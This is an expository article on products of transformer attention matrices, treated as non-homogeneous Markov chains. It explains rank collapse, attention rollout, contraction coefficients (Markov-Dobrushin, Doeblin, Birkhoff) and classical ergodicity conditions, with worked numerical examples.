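# Products of attention matrices: ergodicity, rank collapse and the flattening of attention rollout

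## Attention as repeated averaging of tokens

A transformer is a neural network that splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or columns of a table. It holds a vector of numbers for each token and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes, for each token, a weighted average over all the tokens, which carries information from one position to another. The design dates from 2017, and nearly all large language models and many image models use it.

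When you average a set of numbers in several different ways and then average the results, the differences among them shrink. A deep transformer does this dozens of times in a row, so one might expect all its tokens to end up alike. This repeated averaging is a product of matrices, and probabilists studying random processes called Markov chains worked out how such products behave decades before transformers existed. Their theory explains a good deal about attention but does not describe a whole network, and much of the difficulty lies in distinguishing the two.

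### One transformer layer

Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, derive three new vectors from each row by multiplying X with learned matrices: queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d_k (where d_k is the length of those vectors), gives a score s_ij. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights:

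A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))

The output for token i is a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights given by row i of A. If the value vectors are the rows of V, the outputs for all tokens are the rows of AV.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original model had eight heads of width 64 for token vectors of width 512. It places the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, W_O. Rola (2026) points out in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that this equals a sum over heads, A_1XW_1 + … + A_HXW_H, where W_h is head h's value matrix times its slice of W_O. The sum is more convenient for what follows.

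A skip connection adds the input of the attention step back to its output. Layer normalisation then shifts and rescales each token's vector using that vector's own mean and spread. An MLP, which consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinearity between them, then acts on each position "separately and identically". The MLP has its own skip connection and normalisation.

Multiplying the token matrix X on the right by another matrix changes each row separately, while multiplying it on the left combines rows. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) classify the operations of attention this way in *Attention is not all you need*, and the same distinction applies to the rest of the layer. The value and output projections, the skip connection, the normalisation and the MLP all act on each token separately, so only left multiplication by the attention matrix A moves content from one token to another.

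### Row-stochastic matrices and their products

Every entry of A is positive, and each row sums to one because the softmax divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials in its row. A square matrix with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one is called row-stochastic. The row condition can be written A**1** = **1**, where **1** is the column of n ones. Many language models also hide later tokens from earlier ones by setting the corresponding scores to −∞. This mask makes those weights zero, but the rows still sum to one.

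Products keep the property. If B and C are row-stochastic, BC has no negative entries, and BC**1** = B**1** = **1**.

Now stack L layers of pure attention, that is, attention with no skip connections and no MLPs. Give each layer one head, and leave out normalisation and additive constants. The first layer turns X into A^(1)XW^(1). The second multiplies this by A^(2) on the left and W^(2) on the right. After L layers,

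X^L = A^(L) … A^(2)A^(1) X W^(1)W^(2) … W^(L)

All the mixing of tokens is now on the left of X, and all the token-by-token processing is on the right. The same pattern holds for two heads in succession. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) observes that they behave much like a single head whose attention matrix is the product of theirs.

With H heads per layer, Dong and colleagues expand the formula into a sum of H^L terms, one for each way of choosing a head in every layer. Each term has its own row-stochastic product on the left. The original encoder, with six layers of eight heads, has 262,144 such terms. Most analyses instead average the heads of a layer into one matrix, which is also row-stochastic. Unless stated otherwise, A^(l) denotes this average for layer l. Averaging would lose nothing if all heads shared the same W_h, but in practice they don't,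 so it is a simplification.

### The product as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that jumps at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on where it is now. Seneta, in *Non-negative matrices and Markov chains*, a textbook on the subject, collects these probabilities in a transition matrix, whose entry (i, j) is the probability of a jump from state i to state j. Its rows sum to one, so any attention matrix qualifies, with tokens as the states. (Nothing random happens in the network. The weights just obey the same arithmetic as probabilities.)

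Suppose a random walk starts at token i in the output of the last layer. It moves to token j with probability A^(L)_ij, then takes its next step using row j of A^(L−1), and so on down to the input. Row i of the product A^(L)…A^(1) gives the probabilities of where the walk ends, so it is a distribution over input tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) arrives at the same kind of quantity without using probability. Its method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and sums over all paths, which is equivalent to multiplying the matrices.

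The walk runs in the opposite direction to the computation. The network applies A^(1) to X first, and each later layer multiplies the result on the left. In the 1960s, Pullman gave a probabilistic interpretation of both orders of multiplication. In a right product, each new matrix adds a step at the end of the chain, so entry (i, j) is the probability of going from state i at time 0 to state j at time n. In a left product, each new matrix adds a step at the beginning, so the chain starts at time −n and ends at time 0. A transformer forms a left product, so each added layer adds a step at the start of the walk, which still ends at the input tokens.

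The order of multiplication matters. Suppose there are two tokens, the first layer's attention matrix A^(1) has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the second layer's matrix A^(2) has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The product A^(2)A^(1) has rows (0.74, 0.26) and (0.58, 0.42). Both are averages of the first layer's rows, so the range of the first column narrows from 0.5–0.9 to 0.58–0.74, and no further layer can widen it. The wrong order, A^(1)A^(2), gives rows (0.56, 0.44) and (0.40, 0.60). These rows are as close to each other as those of the correct product, but the 0.40 in the first column is outside the original range.

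Stenflo (2008), in *Perfect sampling from the limit of deterministic products of stochastic matrices*, states that multiplying a product of stochastic matrices on the left by another one never lowers the smallest entry of a column or raises the largest. If the rows become identical, the product equals **1**vᵀ, where v is a probability vector. Another factor B on the left then changes nothing, because B**1**vᵀ = **1**vᵀ. A factor on the right gives **1**(vᵀB), whose rows are still identical but generally differ from vᵀ. Stenflo notes that products extended on the right typically do not converge. A transformer's layers multiply on the left, so its product converges if the rows approach each other.

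The rows can become identical without v approaching equal weights of 1/n. In the example, the common row must end up with between 0.58 and 0.74 of its weight on the first token, whatever the later layers do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) bases its reading of rollout on this distinction between identical and uniform rows. It takes v to be the average of the rows, so its entries show which input tokens carry the weight once the output position no longer matters.

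If every layer had the same attention matrix A, the product would be the power A^L, and the simpler theory of homogeneous chains would cover it. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) iterates a single attention matrix in this way to derive a ranking of tokens modelled on PageRank. In a transformer, however, each layer has its own learned weights, and its attention matrix also depends on the representations that reach it, so A^(2) cannot be computed until the first layer has run. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2023) lists both facts among the main obstacles to applying the classical results. But for a given input, a forward pass produces L fixed matrices, and the theory of non-homogeneous chains, whose transition matrix changes from step to step, applies to their product. Because a different input gives different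 matrices, X^L is not a linear function of X, even though the formula looks like one.

### Collapse in symbols

Write P_L for the product A^(L)…A^(1). Weak ergodicity is the property that its rows become identical as it grows:

(P_L)_ik − (P_L)_jk → 0 as L → ∞, for all tokens i, j and k

*On the asymptotic behaviour of finite Markov chain* (2008) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires the same of the product starting from any later matrix in the sequence. Strong ergodicity also requires the entries to have limits. In left products, the maximum of each column never rises and the minimum never falls, so the entries have limits whenever the rows converge to each other, and weak and strong ergodicity coincide. At finite depth, the usual measure of how much the rows differ is the Dobrushin coefficient κ, half the largest L1 distance between two rows.

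All of this concerns weights. For the token representations, Dong and colleagues define what this text will call the token deviation,

res(X) = X − **1**xᵀ, with x chosen to make ‖X − **1**xᵀ‖ as small as possible

The deviation is what remains of X after subtracting the closest matrix whose rows all equal the same vector x. It is zero exactly when all tokens are equal. If the norm is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the best x is the average token. Wu and colleagues use this version.

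Rank collapse means that all token representations converge to one vector, so res(X^L) tends to zero and X^L approaches a matrix of rank one. Oversmoothing is the same convergence in a graph neural network, where each node averages over its neighbours only. Wu and colleagues treat a transformer as the special case in which every node neighbours every other. Because res(X^L) also tends to zero if all the vectors merely shrink towards zero, Dong and colleagues plot a relative version of it in their experiments.

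Papers use the term "rank collapse" differently. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) defines it as token representations becoming nearly identical, whereas *Force without transmission* (2026) describes convergence onto a single direction. *KiteNorm* (2026) also measures direction, using the average correlation between pairs of tokens. The two criteria can give different results. For example, tokens (1, 1) and (3, 3) point the same way and form a matrix of rank one, but they are not equal, so their deviation is not zero. Once normalisation has given all tokens the same length, tokens that share a direction are equal. *KiteNorm* reports that the various metrics behave similarly in practice.

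### One attention matrix, the product, and the representations

Statements that "attention has low rank" can refer to a single matrix A^(l), to a product over layers, or to the representations X^l. In pure attention, low rank in each of these implies low rank in the next. If one A^(l) has identical rows, so does the whole product. If the product is **1**vᵀ, the output is **1**(vᵀXW), where W is the product of the matrices that multiply X on the right, so the output also has identical rows. The converse implications do not hold, and with a skip connection the forward ones fail too.

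In an attention matrix of rank one, A = **1**vᵀ, all tokens distribute their attention identically. A layer with a skip connection computes X + AXW, so with this A it adds the same vector to every token and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. Rollout accounts for skip connections by replacing each A with ½(I + A), where the identity matrix I represents the skip path. For this A, the matrix ½(I + A) has full rank, and multiplying by it halves the difference between any two rows.

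The product can collapse even when each matrix has full rank. Both matrices in the two-token example above are invertible, but a product of ten such matrices would have rows within about 0.0001 of each other. Rola gives a more extreme case, in which two tokens attend only to each other. Their attention matrix A has full rank, but both rows of ½(I + A) are (½, ½), so the collapse is complete after one layer. In an actual layer with a skip connection, the difference between the two tokens would become (x_1 − x_2)(I − W), where x_1 and x_2 are their vectors. This difference is zero when W = I, which rollout in effect assumes, but generally not for other W.

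Trained networks show the same gap. For DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers, Rola finds a Dobrushin coefficient of 0.0022 for the rollout averaged over 512 images, so its rows are nearly identical. Yet the model's patch representations support tasks that need a separate answer at each pixel, such as segmentation and depth estimation. These abilities imply that the tokens are not interchangeable, but without a measurement of token deviation, we can't rule out that they have become much more alike.

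The representations can have rank one even when the attention matrices and their product do not. If a masked transformer receives the same token n times, with no information about position, all scores are equal and token i gives weight 1/i to each of the first i tokens. The resulting matrix is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so it is invertible, and so is any product of such matrices. But the representations start out identical, so they remain identical at every layer.

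Two separate questions remain. The first is what the product of attention matrices converges to, if it converges, and which tokens hold the weight in the common row. The second is whether the representations of a full network, with its skip connections, MLPs and normalisation, also collapse when the product does.

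## Contraction coefficients for stochastic matrices, 1906–1956

To tell whether a long product of attention matrices collapses, it helps to have a measure of how much each matrix shrinks the differences that can be multiplied across layers. Markov found one, now called the Dobrushin coefficient κ, in the 1906 paper that introduced Markov chains.

Three tokens are enough to see how it works. Let A be the attention matrix with rows

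(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)
(0.1, 0.3, 0.6)

Each token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself. The attention weights of tokens 1 and 3 are mirror images, and both tokens attend more to token 2 than to each other.

### Markov's inequality

Seneta's *Markov and the Creation of Markov Chains* traces Markov's paper to a dispute with P. A. Nekrasov. As Markov read him, Nekrasov had claimed in 1902 that the law of large numbers (the average of many random quantities approaches its expected value) holds only when the quantities are pairwise independent. Markov wanted a counterexample, so he needed a sequence of dependent quantities in which the influence of the starting point fades.

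Sheynin (2004), in *Probability and Statistics Russian papers*, gives an English translation of the argument. Take a chain whose states carry numerical values. For each starting state, compute the expected value i steps later. Markov proved that the gap between the largest and the smallest of these expectations is less than H times the gap one step earlier, where H is a constant between 0 and 1. If x is the column of values and P the transition matrix, the expectations are the entries of Pⁱx. Write osc(x) for the largest entry of x minus the smallest. Seneta restates Markov's result in matrix form:

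osc(Px) ≤ κ(P) osc(x), where κ(P) = ½ max over i, j of Σ_k |p_ik − p_jk|

The proof takes a few lines. For any two rows i and j,

(Px)_i − (Px)_j = Σ_k (p_ik − p_jk) x_k

Both rows sum to one, so the coefficients p_ik − p_jk sum to zero. The positive coefficients sum to s and the negative ones to −s, so s is half the L1 distance between the rows. The right-hand side is largest if all the positive coefficients multiply the largest entry of x and all the negative ones multiply the smallest, so it is at most s·max(x) − s·min(x) = s·osc(x). The inequality follows because s is at most κ(P) for every pair of rows.

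In the example, rows 1 and 3 differ by (0.5, 0, −0.5), which gives s = 0.5. The other two pairs of rows each give 0.4, so κ(A) = 0.5. Multiplying (1, 0, 0) by A gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), so the spread falls from 1 to 0.5, the upper bound given by the inequality. The vector (0, 1, 0) becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.3), whose spread of 0.3 is below the bound.

Some x always attains the bound. If rows i and j are the furthest apart, one such x is 1 at the tokens to which row i gives more weight than row j, and 0 elsewhere. Then osc(x) = 1 and outputs i and j differ by exactly κ(P), so κ(P) is the exact worst-case factor. *Dobrushin ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones, and beyond* (Gaubert and Qu, 2013) proves the corresponding result for a much wider class of averaging operations, including some that describe quantum channels.

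For a transformer, x can be any column of the token matrix X, which holds one coordinate of every token's vector. Averaging with attention weights therefore shrinks the spread of each coordinate to at most κ times its previous value. The value matrix recombines the coordinates and can increase the differences between tokens again.

Markov assumed that every transition probability was positive, which guarantees κ < 1. In a commentary that Sheynin translates along with the paper, N. A. Sapogov remarks that one column without zeros would have been enough. According to Seneta, S. N. Bernstein had already noticed this. After 1906, Markov dropped the coefficient and used other methods in his papers on chains.

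### Doeblin, Dobrushin and the overlap of two rows

The coefficient also has a second form:

κ(P) = 1 − min over i, j of Σ_k min(p_ik, p_jk)

The sum is the overlap of rows i and j, the weight they place on the same tokens. The two forms agree because min(a, b) = ½(a + b − |a − b|), and summing this over k shows that the overlap equals one minus half the L1 distance. Rows 1 and 3 of A overlap by 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5, which again gives κ(A) = 0.5.

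The second form can be interpreted using random walks. If one walker starts at token i and another at token j, their next steps can be coordinated, without changing the probabilities of either walk, so that both land on the same token with probability equal to the overlap. Once they meet, they can move together. So κ(P) is the chance that they fail to meet in one step from the worst pair of starting tokens.

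Wolfgang Doeblin studied chains with changing transition matrices in a 1937 paper published by the university in Brno. *On the historical development of the theory of finite inhomogeneous Markov chains* (Seneta, 1973) calls the paper little known and compares its conditions with those that Hajnal published in 1958. Roland Dobrushin reached the coefficient while studying a different problem, which was when sums along a chain with changing transition matrices approach a normal distribution (*Central Limit Theorem for Nonstationary Markov Chains. I*, 1956). *A Martingale Proof of Dobrushin’s Theorem for Non-Homogeneous Markov Chains* (Sethuraman and Varadhan, 2004) describes his answer as definitive. Markov had worked on the same kind of limit theorem for chains with a fixed transition matrix, but apparently never applied his coefficient to it.

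Dobrushin's version concerns distributions, which multiply P from the left. For any two probability vectors μ and ν, written as rows,

‖μP − νP‖₁ ≤ κ(P) ‖μ − ν‖₁

and again no smaller constant works for every pair. The distributions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at L1 distance 2. One step with A turns them into rows 1 and 3, at distance 1. Gaubert and Qu show that the two contractions, of column vectors in spread and of distributions in L1 distance, must have the same rate because one is the dual of the other.

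The L1 and overlap forms define the same coefficient, but sources attribute it differently. Gaubert and Qu attach Doeblin's name to the L1 form and Dobrushin's to the overlap form. Ipsen's lecture slides, *Coefficients of Ergodicity*, credit Doeblin with using the overlap form for convergence rates. Seneta prefers "Markov-Dobrushin coefficient" because the L1 form is implicit in Markov's 1906 paper.

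### The coefficient of a product

The property that makes κ useful for stacks of layers is

κ(PQ) ≤ κ(P) κ(Q)

To prove it, choose an x for which the product attains its own bound, so that osc(PQx) = κ(PQ) osc(x). Then apply Markov's inequality twice, first to P acting on Qx and then to Q acting on x:

κ(PQ) osc(x) = osc(PQx) ≤ κ(P) osc(Qx) ≤ κ(P) κ(Q) osc(x)

Dividing by osc(x) finishes the proof. Ipsen and Selee (2011) prove the same inequality from Dobrushin's version in their survey *Ergodicity Coefficients Defined by Vector Norms*. For L attention layers, the inequality gives κ(P_L) ≤ κ(A^(L)) … κ(A^(1)), whatever the order of the factors. For an infinite sequence, whether this bound goes to zero depends on whether, and how quickly, the individual coefficients approach 1.

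Squaring the example matrix gives the rows (0.43, 0.39, 0.18), (0.26, 0.48, 0.26) and (0.18, 0.39, 0.43). Rows 1 and 3 are still the furthest apart, and κ(A²) = 0.25, which is exactly 0.5². The rows of A^L approach (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), or about (0.286, 0.429, 0.286), so token 2 ends up with 1.5 times the weight of each of the others. Seneta derives from Markov's inequality that every entry of P^L lies within κ(P)^L of its limit, so after ten layers with matrix A all entries are within 0.001 of the common row.

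The coefficient also limits how far the common row can move when the weights change. Ipsen and Selee give a bound for powers of a single matrix, taken from a 1988 paper by Seneta. If the entries in each row of P change by at most e in total, the common row changes by at most e/(1 − κ(P)) in total. For A, this bound is 2e. When κ is close to 1, a small change in the attention weights could shift the common row far.

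For different matrices, the product of their coefficients often overestimates the coefficient of their product. Swapping the labels of tokens 1 and 2 in A gives a matrix A′ with rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), whose coefficient is also 0.5. The product of the two coefficients is 0.25, but κ(AA′) is only 0.20, because A and A′ best preserve different differences between tokens. With two tokens there is only one difference to preserve, so κ reduces to |p_11 − p_21| and the coefficient of a product equals the product of the coefficients. The earlier estimate for a product of ten two-token matrices, each with κ = 0.4, follows from this rule.

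The coefficient of a weighted average of stochastic matrices is at most the weighted average of their coefficients, because L1 distances obey the triangle inequality. So averaging the heads of a layer can't give a κ above the heads' average κ. Google's PageRank matrix is a weighted average of a stochastic matrix S, with weight α, and a matrix of identical rows, with weight 1 − α. A matrix of identical rows has coefficient 0, and Ipsen and Selee obtain a coefficient of ακ(S), which is at most α, for the mixture. The identity matrix has coefficient 1, and averaging A equally with it raises κ from 0.5 to 0.75.

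### Why the second eigenvalue is not enough

Textbooks usually measure how fast the powers P^L of a single stochastic matrix P converge by its second eigenvalue. Every stochastic matrix has the eigenvalue 1, with the constant vector **1** as its eigenvector. Let λ_2 be the next largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If |λ_2| < 1, the differences between the rows of P^L shrink roughly as |λ_2|^L.

Markov's inequality bounds this eigenvalue. Let v be an eigenvector for λ_2 with entries that are not all equal. Since Pv = λ_2v, the spread of Pv is |λ_2| osc(v), and it is also at most κ(P) osc(v). Hence

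|λ_2(P)| ≤ κ(P)

(The inequality also holds for v with complex entries if its spread is defined as the largest |v_i − v_j|.) The eigenvalues of A are 1, 0.5 and 0.3, and (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector for 0.5, so |λ_2| is 0.5, the same as κ(A). Since κ(A^L) is at least |λ_2|^L and at most κ(A)^L, it is exactly 0.5^L for every L.

The coefficient κ(P) and the eigenvalue λ_2 don't always agree, though. Ipsen gives the matrix with rows (0, ½, ½), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0, but its coefficient is ½, and its rows become identical only when it is squared. So λ_2 = 0, unlike κ(P) = 0, doesn't imply that a matrix has collapsed.

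The more serious problem is that λ_2 is not submultiplicative for products of different matrices, which Ipsen and Selee give as their reason for looking for a replacement. A small change to Ipsen's matrix gives an example. Let S be the matrix in which token 1 attends only to token 2, token 2 only to token 3, and token 3 only to itself. Let T be S with labels 1 and 2 swapped, so that token 2 attends only to token 1, token 1 only to token 3, and token 3 only to itself. Both have eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0, and each collapses completely when squared, since every token then leads to token 3. But the product ST has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). When the two matrices alternate, a walker at token 1 steps to token 2 and back forever. Every power of ST equals ST, so there is no further collapse, although λ_2 is zero for both factors.

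The example also works without the zeros, which only a mask could produce. If we replace S by 0.97S plus 0.01 in every entry, and do the same with T, both matrices become positive and λ_2 is still zero for each. For the product of the two matrices, λ_2 is 0.97², about 0.94. The coefficient κ is 0.97 for each matrix, so multiplying the coefficients also gives 0.97², and this time the bound is exact.

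The original S also shows a weakness of κ. Its first two rows don't overlap, so κ(S) = 1, and multiplying coefficients only bounds κ(S²) by 1, even though S² has identical rows. Gaubert and Qu describe the usual remedy in work on consensus algorithms, in which a network of processors repeatedly averages its values. The remedy is to bound the coefficient of every block of p consecutive factors instead of every single factor. For graph attention, Wu and colleagues instead use the joint spectral radius of a set of matrices, which is the largest growth rate per factor that long products drawn from the set can reach. Once the constant direction has been removed, a value below 1 means that every such product collapses exponentially. For the two positive matrices above, the value is 0.97, even though each matrix alone would give 0.

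### Doeblin's bound

Computing κ requires comparing every pair of rows. A cruder estimate needs only the smallest entry of the matrix. If every entry of an n × n stochastic matrix is at least ε, then any two rows share at least ε in each of n columns. Their overlap is at least nε, and so

κ(P) ≤ 1 − nε

This is Doeblin's bound. For A, with n = 3 and ε = 0.1, it gives 0.7, while the true value is 0.5. In the random walk, each step from any token is a uniform jump with probability nε and follows some other rule the rest of the time. After a uniform jump, the walker's position does not depend on where it was before.

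The jump doesn't have to be uniform. *Occupancy distributions in Markov chains via Doeblin's ergodicity coefficient* (Chestnut and Lladser, 2010) uses a finer quantity, the sum of the column minima, and shows that it too satisfies an inequality of submultiplicative type. Ipsen and Selee prove that one minus this sum is never less than κ. In A the column minima are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so one minus their sum is 0.5, which equals κ(A). From any of the three tokens, a walker has probability ½ of making the same jump, which lands on the three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

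The bound from column minima can be loose, however. In the matrix with rows (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½), every pair of rows overlaps by ½, so κ = ½, but every column contains a zero, so the column minima give only the trivial bound of 1. Ipsen and Selee call a matrix scrambling if every pair of its rows shares a column in which both entries are positive. This condition is equivalent to κ < 1 and weaker than having a column without zeros.

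Masked attention has such a column. Hiding later tokens makes ε zero and Doeblin's bound useless, but every token can still attend to the first one. The first token in turn attends only to itself, so its row overlaps with row i by exactly the weight a_i1 that token i gives to the first token. The column minima show that no pair of rows can do worse than the smallest of these weights. So for a masked matrix

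κ(A) = 1 − min over i of a_i1

and a single token that ignores the first one is enough to bring κ close to 1.

Without a mask, a bound on the scores gives a bound on ε. If the scores in each row differ by at most w, the softmax gives every token a weight of at least e^(−w)/n, so κ ≤ 1 − e^(−w) for any number of tokens. This bound weakens quickly as w grows, and is already 0.993 at w = 5. In most trained models the smallest weights are so close to zero that Doeblin's bound is barely below 1.

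### Hilbert's metric and the Birkhoff coefficient

The L1 distance depends on differences between weights. Hilbert's projective metric depends on their ratios. For two vectors x and y with positive entries,

d_H(x, y) = ln [ max_i (x_i/y_i) / min_i (x_i/y_i) ]

Multiplying x or y by a positive number does not change this distance, which is zero when one vector is a multiple of the other. The ratios between rows 1 and 3 of A are 6, 1 and 1/6, so the distance between the rows is ln 36, about 3.58.

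*Birkhoff’s version of Hilbert’s metric and its applications in analysis* (2013) credits Garrett Birkhoff and Hans Samelson with discovering independently, in the 1950s, that this metric gives a short proof that many positive linear maps have a positive eigenvector. The definition is "rather complicated", as *The Contraction Mapping Approach to the Perron-Frobenius Theory* puts it, but in this metric every matrix with positive entries brings vectors closer together. The Birkhoff coefficient τ_B(P) is the worst-case factor, the largest possible ratio of d_H(xP, yP) to d_H(x, y). Birkhoff published an explicit formula in 1957, for which *An alternative derivation of Birkhoff’s formula for the contraction coefficient* gives a proof by elementary calculus:

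τ_B(P) = tanh(Δ/4), where Δ = max over i, j, k, l of ln [ p_ik p_jl / (p_jk p_il) ]

Here Δ is the largest Hilbert distance between two rows. For A, Δ = ln 36. Since tanh(Δ/4) = (e^(Δ/2) − 1)/(e^(Δ/2) + 1), the coefficient is (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 5/7, or about 0.714. Like κ, τ_B is submultiplicative, because the worst-case factor for two maps applied in succession is at most the product of their individual worst-case factors. The upper bound on τ_B(A²) is therefore (5/7)², or about 0.51, and the actual value is 0.41.

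Seneta notes that τ_B(P) is never smaller than κ(P) for a stochastic matrix P. The table compares the measures on four matrices. "Cyclic" is the matrix with rows (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½). The last column gives the values for Ipsen's matrix, which has λ_2 = 0.

| Measure | A | A² | Cyclic | Ipsen's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvalue, absolute value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
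| κ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − sum of column minima | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doeblin's bound, 1 − nε | 0.7 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Birkhoff coefficient | 0.714 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

The Birkhoff coefficient is 1 whenever one row has a zero where another does not, since the ratio in Δ is then infinite. That rules it out for a single masked attention matrix, even one with a small κ. For unmasked attention it has a convenient property. The sums by which the softmax divides cancel in the ratio, which leaves

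Δ = max over i, j, k, l of (s_ik + s_jl − s_jk − s_il)

So Δ for a single head can be computed directly from the scores. If the scores in each row differ by at most w, then Δ ≤ 2w and κ ≤ τ_B ≤ tanh(w/2). This always improves on the bound 1 − e^(−w) from the previous section, though for w = 5 it only lowers the bound from 0.993 to 0.987.

The same cancellation makes the coefficient useful beyond stochastic matrices, because multiplying any row or column of P by a positive number changes neither Δ nor τ_B. In a graph network, a nonlinearity such as leaky ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small positive constant) in effect rescales the rows of the averaging matrix, separately for each coordinate. The rows then no longer sum to one, so Markov's inequality does not apply, but the Birkhoff coefficient is unchanged. However, Hilbert's metric ignores scale, so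 this argument shows only that the rows of a product become proportional to one another. Without fixed row sums, they need not become equal.

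## Conditions for a whole sequence of matrices to converge, 1958–2005

If every layer has κ below 1, each one brings the rows of the product closer together. Infinitely many layers may still not make the rows equal, because the values of κ can approach 1 so fast that their product has a positive limit. The statistician John Hajnal studied this problem in *Weak ergodicity in non-homogeneous Markov chains* (1958), and most later conditions build on his definitions.

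The stricter form of weak ergodicity requires the rows of A^(L)…A^(p+1) to approach each other for every starting point p. It covers every p because, if A^(1) had identical rows and every later attention matrix were the identity, the product from the first layer on would always have identical rows even though no later layer mixes anything. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), following Seneta's textbook, restates weak ergodicity as the condition that a single number, κ(A^(L)…A^(p+1)), tends to 0 for every p.

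Hajnal also used the scrambling matrices of the previous section, in which any two rows overlap, so that κ < 1. A product with at least one scrambling factor is itself scrambling, because the other factors have κ ≤ 1.

### The sum of 1 − κ

Write a_l for 1 − κ(A^(l)), the overlap of the two least similar rows in layer l. Since 1 − a ≤ e^(−a) for any number a,

κ(P_L) ≤ (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) … (1 − a_L) ≤ exp(−(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_L))

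If the sum a_1 + a_2 + … grows without bound, the right-hand side goes to zero. This remains true after dropping the first p terms, so the sequence is weakly ergodic. The order of the factors doesn't matter either. In *Partial Norms and the Convergence of General Products of Matrices*, Neumann and Schneider (1997) prove the result even for products in which new factors can enter at any position. It is enough, for example, that infinitely many of the coefficients stay below some fixed number less than 1, even if the layers in between are identity matrices.

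Two tokens show what happens when the sum is finite. Let each token in layer l give weight a_l/2 to the other and keep the rest, so that κ(A^(l)) = 1 − a_l. With a_l = 1/(l+1), the sum diverges and κ(P_L) = 1/(L+1). The rows become identical, but slowly: after 100 layers, about 1% of the original difference remains. With a_l = 1/(l+1)², the sum is finite and

κ(P_L) = (L+2)/(2(L+1)) → ½

Every layer still brings the tokens closer, but as the number of layers grows, their difference approaches half its original size rather than zero. The product approaches the matrix with rows (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾).

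For two tokens, a finite sum rules out collapse unless some κ is zero, because the coefficient of a product equals the product of the coefficients. With three or more tokens, a sequence with a finite sum may or may not collapse. The matrix S of the previous section, which sends a walker from tokens 1, 2, 3 to tokens 2, 3, 3, has κ(S) = 1. A sequence consisting only of S therefore has a sum of zero, yet it collapses after two layers.

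Grouping the layers into blocks closes this gap. A sequence is weakly ergodic exactly when we can cut it into consecutive blocks for which the sum of 1 − κ(block) diverges. The argument above, applied to blocks, shows that divergence implies weak ergodicity. Conversely, if the sequence is weakly ergodic, we can choose a first block long enough to bring its κ below ½, then do the same from the next layer, and so on. We can restart at each new layer because the definition of weak ergodicity covers every starting point. Each block adds at least ½ to the sum, so the sum diverges. Chestnut and Lladser's history of the subject shows a similar progression, from a condition of Markov's that was only sufficient to later ones that were also necessary, including one of Doeblin's.

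A product can lose much of its rank even when the sequence is not weakly ergodic. *Products of Stochastic Matrices and Applications* (Cohn, 1989) describes this case for products in which each new factor multiplies on the right. A walker on n states eventually settles into one of at most n groups of states, whose membership may change from step to step. Weak ergodicity corresponds to a single group. Within one group's columns, the rows become proportional to each other, so the product approaches a matrix whose rank is at most the number of groups.

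### Good matrices with a bad product

The powers of a single matrix A approach a matrix with identical rows if every walk ends up in the same closed group of tokens and does not cycle within it. Stenflo illustrates the two ways to fail with four-token examples. In one, the tokens form two pairs, and neither pair attends to the other. In the other, two tokens attend only to each other, so a walker alternates between them forever. Matrices that avoid both failures are often called ergodic, and Wolfowitz called them indecomposable and aperiodic.

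Hajnal pointed out that ergodic matrices can have a product that is not ergodic, as S and T in the previous section do. S and its mirror image B, which sends a walker from tokens 1, 2, 3 to tokens 1, 1, 2, are another such pair. Alone, B also collapses after two steps, with every walk at token 1. But a step with B and then one with S takes the walker from tokens 1, 2, 3 to tokens 2, 2, 3. So BS has two fixed states, tokens 2 and 3, and (BS)^k = BS for every k. In a pure-attention stack that applies S and B alternately, with value matrices equal to the identity, tokens 2 and 3 would have their original vectors after every pair of layers.

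Mott and Schneider (1957), in *Matrix Norms applied to Weakly Ergodic Markov Chains*, give a similar pair of 4 × 4 matrices, Q and R, and then modify Q to obtain weak ergodicity. In the nth copy of Q they move weight α_n into each of two zero entries in the first row, then alternate these copies with R. The resulting chain is weakly ergodic if the α_n have an infinite sum, even if they tend to zero.

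Wolfowitz (1963), in *Products of indecomposable, aperiodic, stochastic matrices*, found the condition that excludes pairs like B and S. The condition is that every finite product of matrices from a given finite set of stochastic matrices, in any order and with repetitions allowed, is ergodic. Then for every ε > 0 there is a length beyond which the rows of every product differ by at most ε, so every infinite sequence drawn from the set collapses.

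Wolfowitz's condition has to cover every finite product of matrices from the set. If some product W is not ergodic, repeating its factors forever gives a sequence from the set that does not collapse. For B and S, the product BS is an example. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a finite set.

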